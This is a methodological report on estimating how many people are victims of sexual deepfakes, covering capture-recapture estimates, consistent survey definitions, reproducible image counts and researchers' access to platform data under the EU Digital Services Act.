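Suppose a police force has a list of 200 victims of sexual deepfakes in one year, a helpline has a list of 150, and 30 people are on both. The helpline has therefore recorded 30 of the 200 people known to the police, or 15%. If it has recorded 15% of all victims too, its 150 cases imply a total of

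200 × 150 / 30 = 1,000

The two lists contain 320 different people, so about 680 victims are on neither. Because only 30 people appear on both lists, chance alone makes the estimated total number of victims uncertain. A standard approximation gives a 95% range of about 700 to 1,260 for that total.

The method assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that a victim on the police list is just as likely as other victims to be on the helpline's. This often isn't true. Suppose 15 of the 30 shared victims called the helpline only because the police referred them. Without the referrals, the helpline would have had 135 cases and 15 matches, and the estimate would have been 200 × 135 / 15 = 1,800. The referrals reduce the estimate to 1,000, little more than half of that.

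Dependence can also make the estimate too high. If victims who have spoken to the police see no need to call a helpline, the overlap might be only ten people, and the formula would give 3,000. In general, if people on one list are k times as likely as the average victim to be on the other, the estimate is the true total divided by k. If people on the police list are twice as likely to be on the helpline's, the estimate is half the true total.

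Two news-based databases would be a poor choice for this method because both will probably include famous cases and miss obscure ones, which would make the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Records from schools and police might be more independent, and a third list helps researchers test whether the other two are dependent. But adding more lists can't reveal victims who had no chance of appearing on any of them, such as a woman who never discovers that a colleague has made fake nudes of her.

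Matching the cases is difficult too. Helplines promise confidentiality, so researchers may have to compare ages, dates and places instead of names. If they missed five of the 30 matches, the estimate would rise from 1,000 to 1,200. Both lists also have to cover the same place, period and kind of abuse.

### Keeping a series comparable

Repeated measurement requires a fixed definition. Safe Online's *Disrupting Harm*, the project behind UNICEF's survey, reported first-round rates of online sexual exploitation and abuse ranging from 1% of children in Viet Nam to 20% in the Philippines. UNICEF Innocenti now reports 6% and 43% for the same countries, using data from 2020–2021. The newer measure includes receiving unwanted sexual images, which 31% of children in the Philippines reported. A reader comparing the two publications could easily think that abuse had more than doubled.

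UNICEF Innocenti was more careful when it added the question about AI. It still based its main measure on the seven older questions and reported the AI results separately. Ofcom did something similar in a repeated survey of British children. The second wave asked about more kinds of harmful content, so Ofcom's researchers excluded 27 children who had seen only the newly added kinds when they compared the waves.

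When researchers have to change a survey question, they can give the old wording to half the sample and the new wording to the other half. If 3% say yes to the old question and 4.5% to the new one, a rise of that size the following year may be due only to the wording. When researchers replace a classifier, they can make the same comparison by running the old and new versions together for a period, as AI companies can.

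The list of places to search, by contrast, should be updated, because a fixed list will miss new sites. Suppose researchers find 100,000 deepfake videos on 40 sites. A year later, those sites have 90,000, and 20 newly found sites have another 60,000. Counting only the original sites gives a fall of 10%, while counting all 60 gives a rise of 50%. If ten of the newly found sites already existed at the first count and held 25,000 videos that the researchers missed, the true rise is 20%. Researchers should therefore publish results for the old and new lists separately and record when each new site opened.

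Others can repeat a count only if they know how it was done. Bouchaud named the version of Gemini that described the images and listed the questions put to it, which is more than most vendors publish. A future researcher would also need the code, the exact prompts and access to the same model, which Google may have withdrawn. Bouchaud confirmed the results by checking 100 images by hand. That is enough to catch a serious fault, but if half of the 100 showed people in minimal attire, the margin of error would be ten percentage points either way. Publishing a few thousand hand-checked labels would let others test a replacement model against the original without republishing the abusive pictures.

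### Access to platform data

The EU's Digital Services Act is meant to give researchers the data for this kind of work. Article 40 requires the largest platforms to give qualifying researchers, including those at nonprofits, access to data that is already public. Researchers who need non-public data can apply to a national regulator (Ireland's, for X), which vets them and then requests the data from the platform. Both routes are only for research on "systemic risks" in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content. A platform can ask the regulator to amend a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken its security.

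X has resisted even the simpler route. In December 2025 the European Commission fined the company €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch's research into sexual images made without consent. Lawsuits can discourage researchers too. Musk sued CCDH in 2023 over how it collected data from X for a study of hate speech. A court dismissed the case, but an appeal was still pending when CCDH published its Grok estimate.

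Researchers can get data from an analytics company instead of asking the platform. Conger and colleagues got their count of Grok's posts from one called Tweet Binder. This worked well for a single news story, but repeating the count for years would depend on X continuing to let such companies collect its posts, at a price researchers can afford.

According to AI Forensics, the Digital Services Act didn't cover Grok's website and app in January 2026, so researchers had no right to data from the places where people were making the most explicit images. Even with access, they couldn't have downloaded everything, because possessing child sexual abuse material is a crime in most countries. CCDH took steps to avoid viewing any.

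The Commission's order requires X to keep its internal documents and data about Grok until the end of 2026. X could then delete the prompts and original photographs needed to determine how many of the three million images were abusive, unless the Commission extends the order or another legal duty applies.
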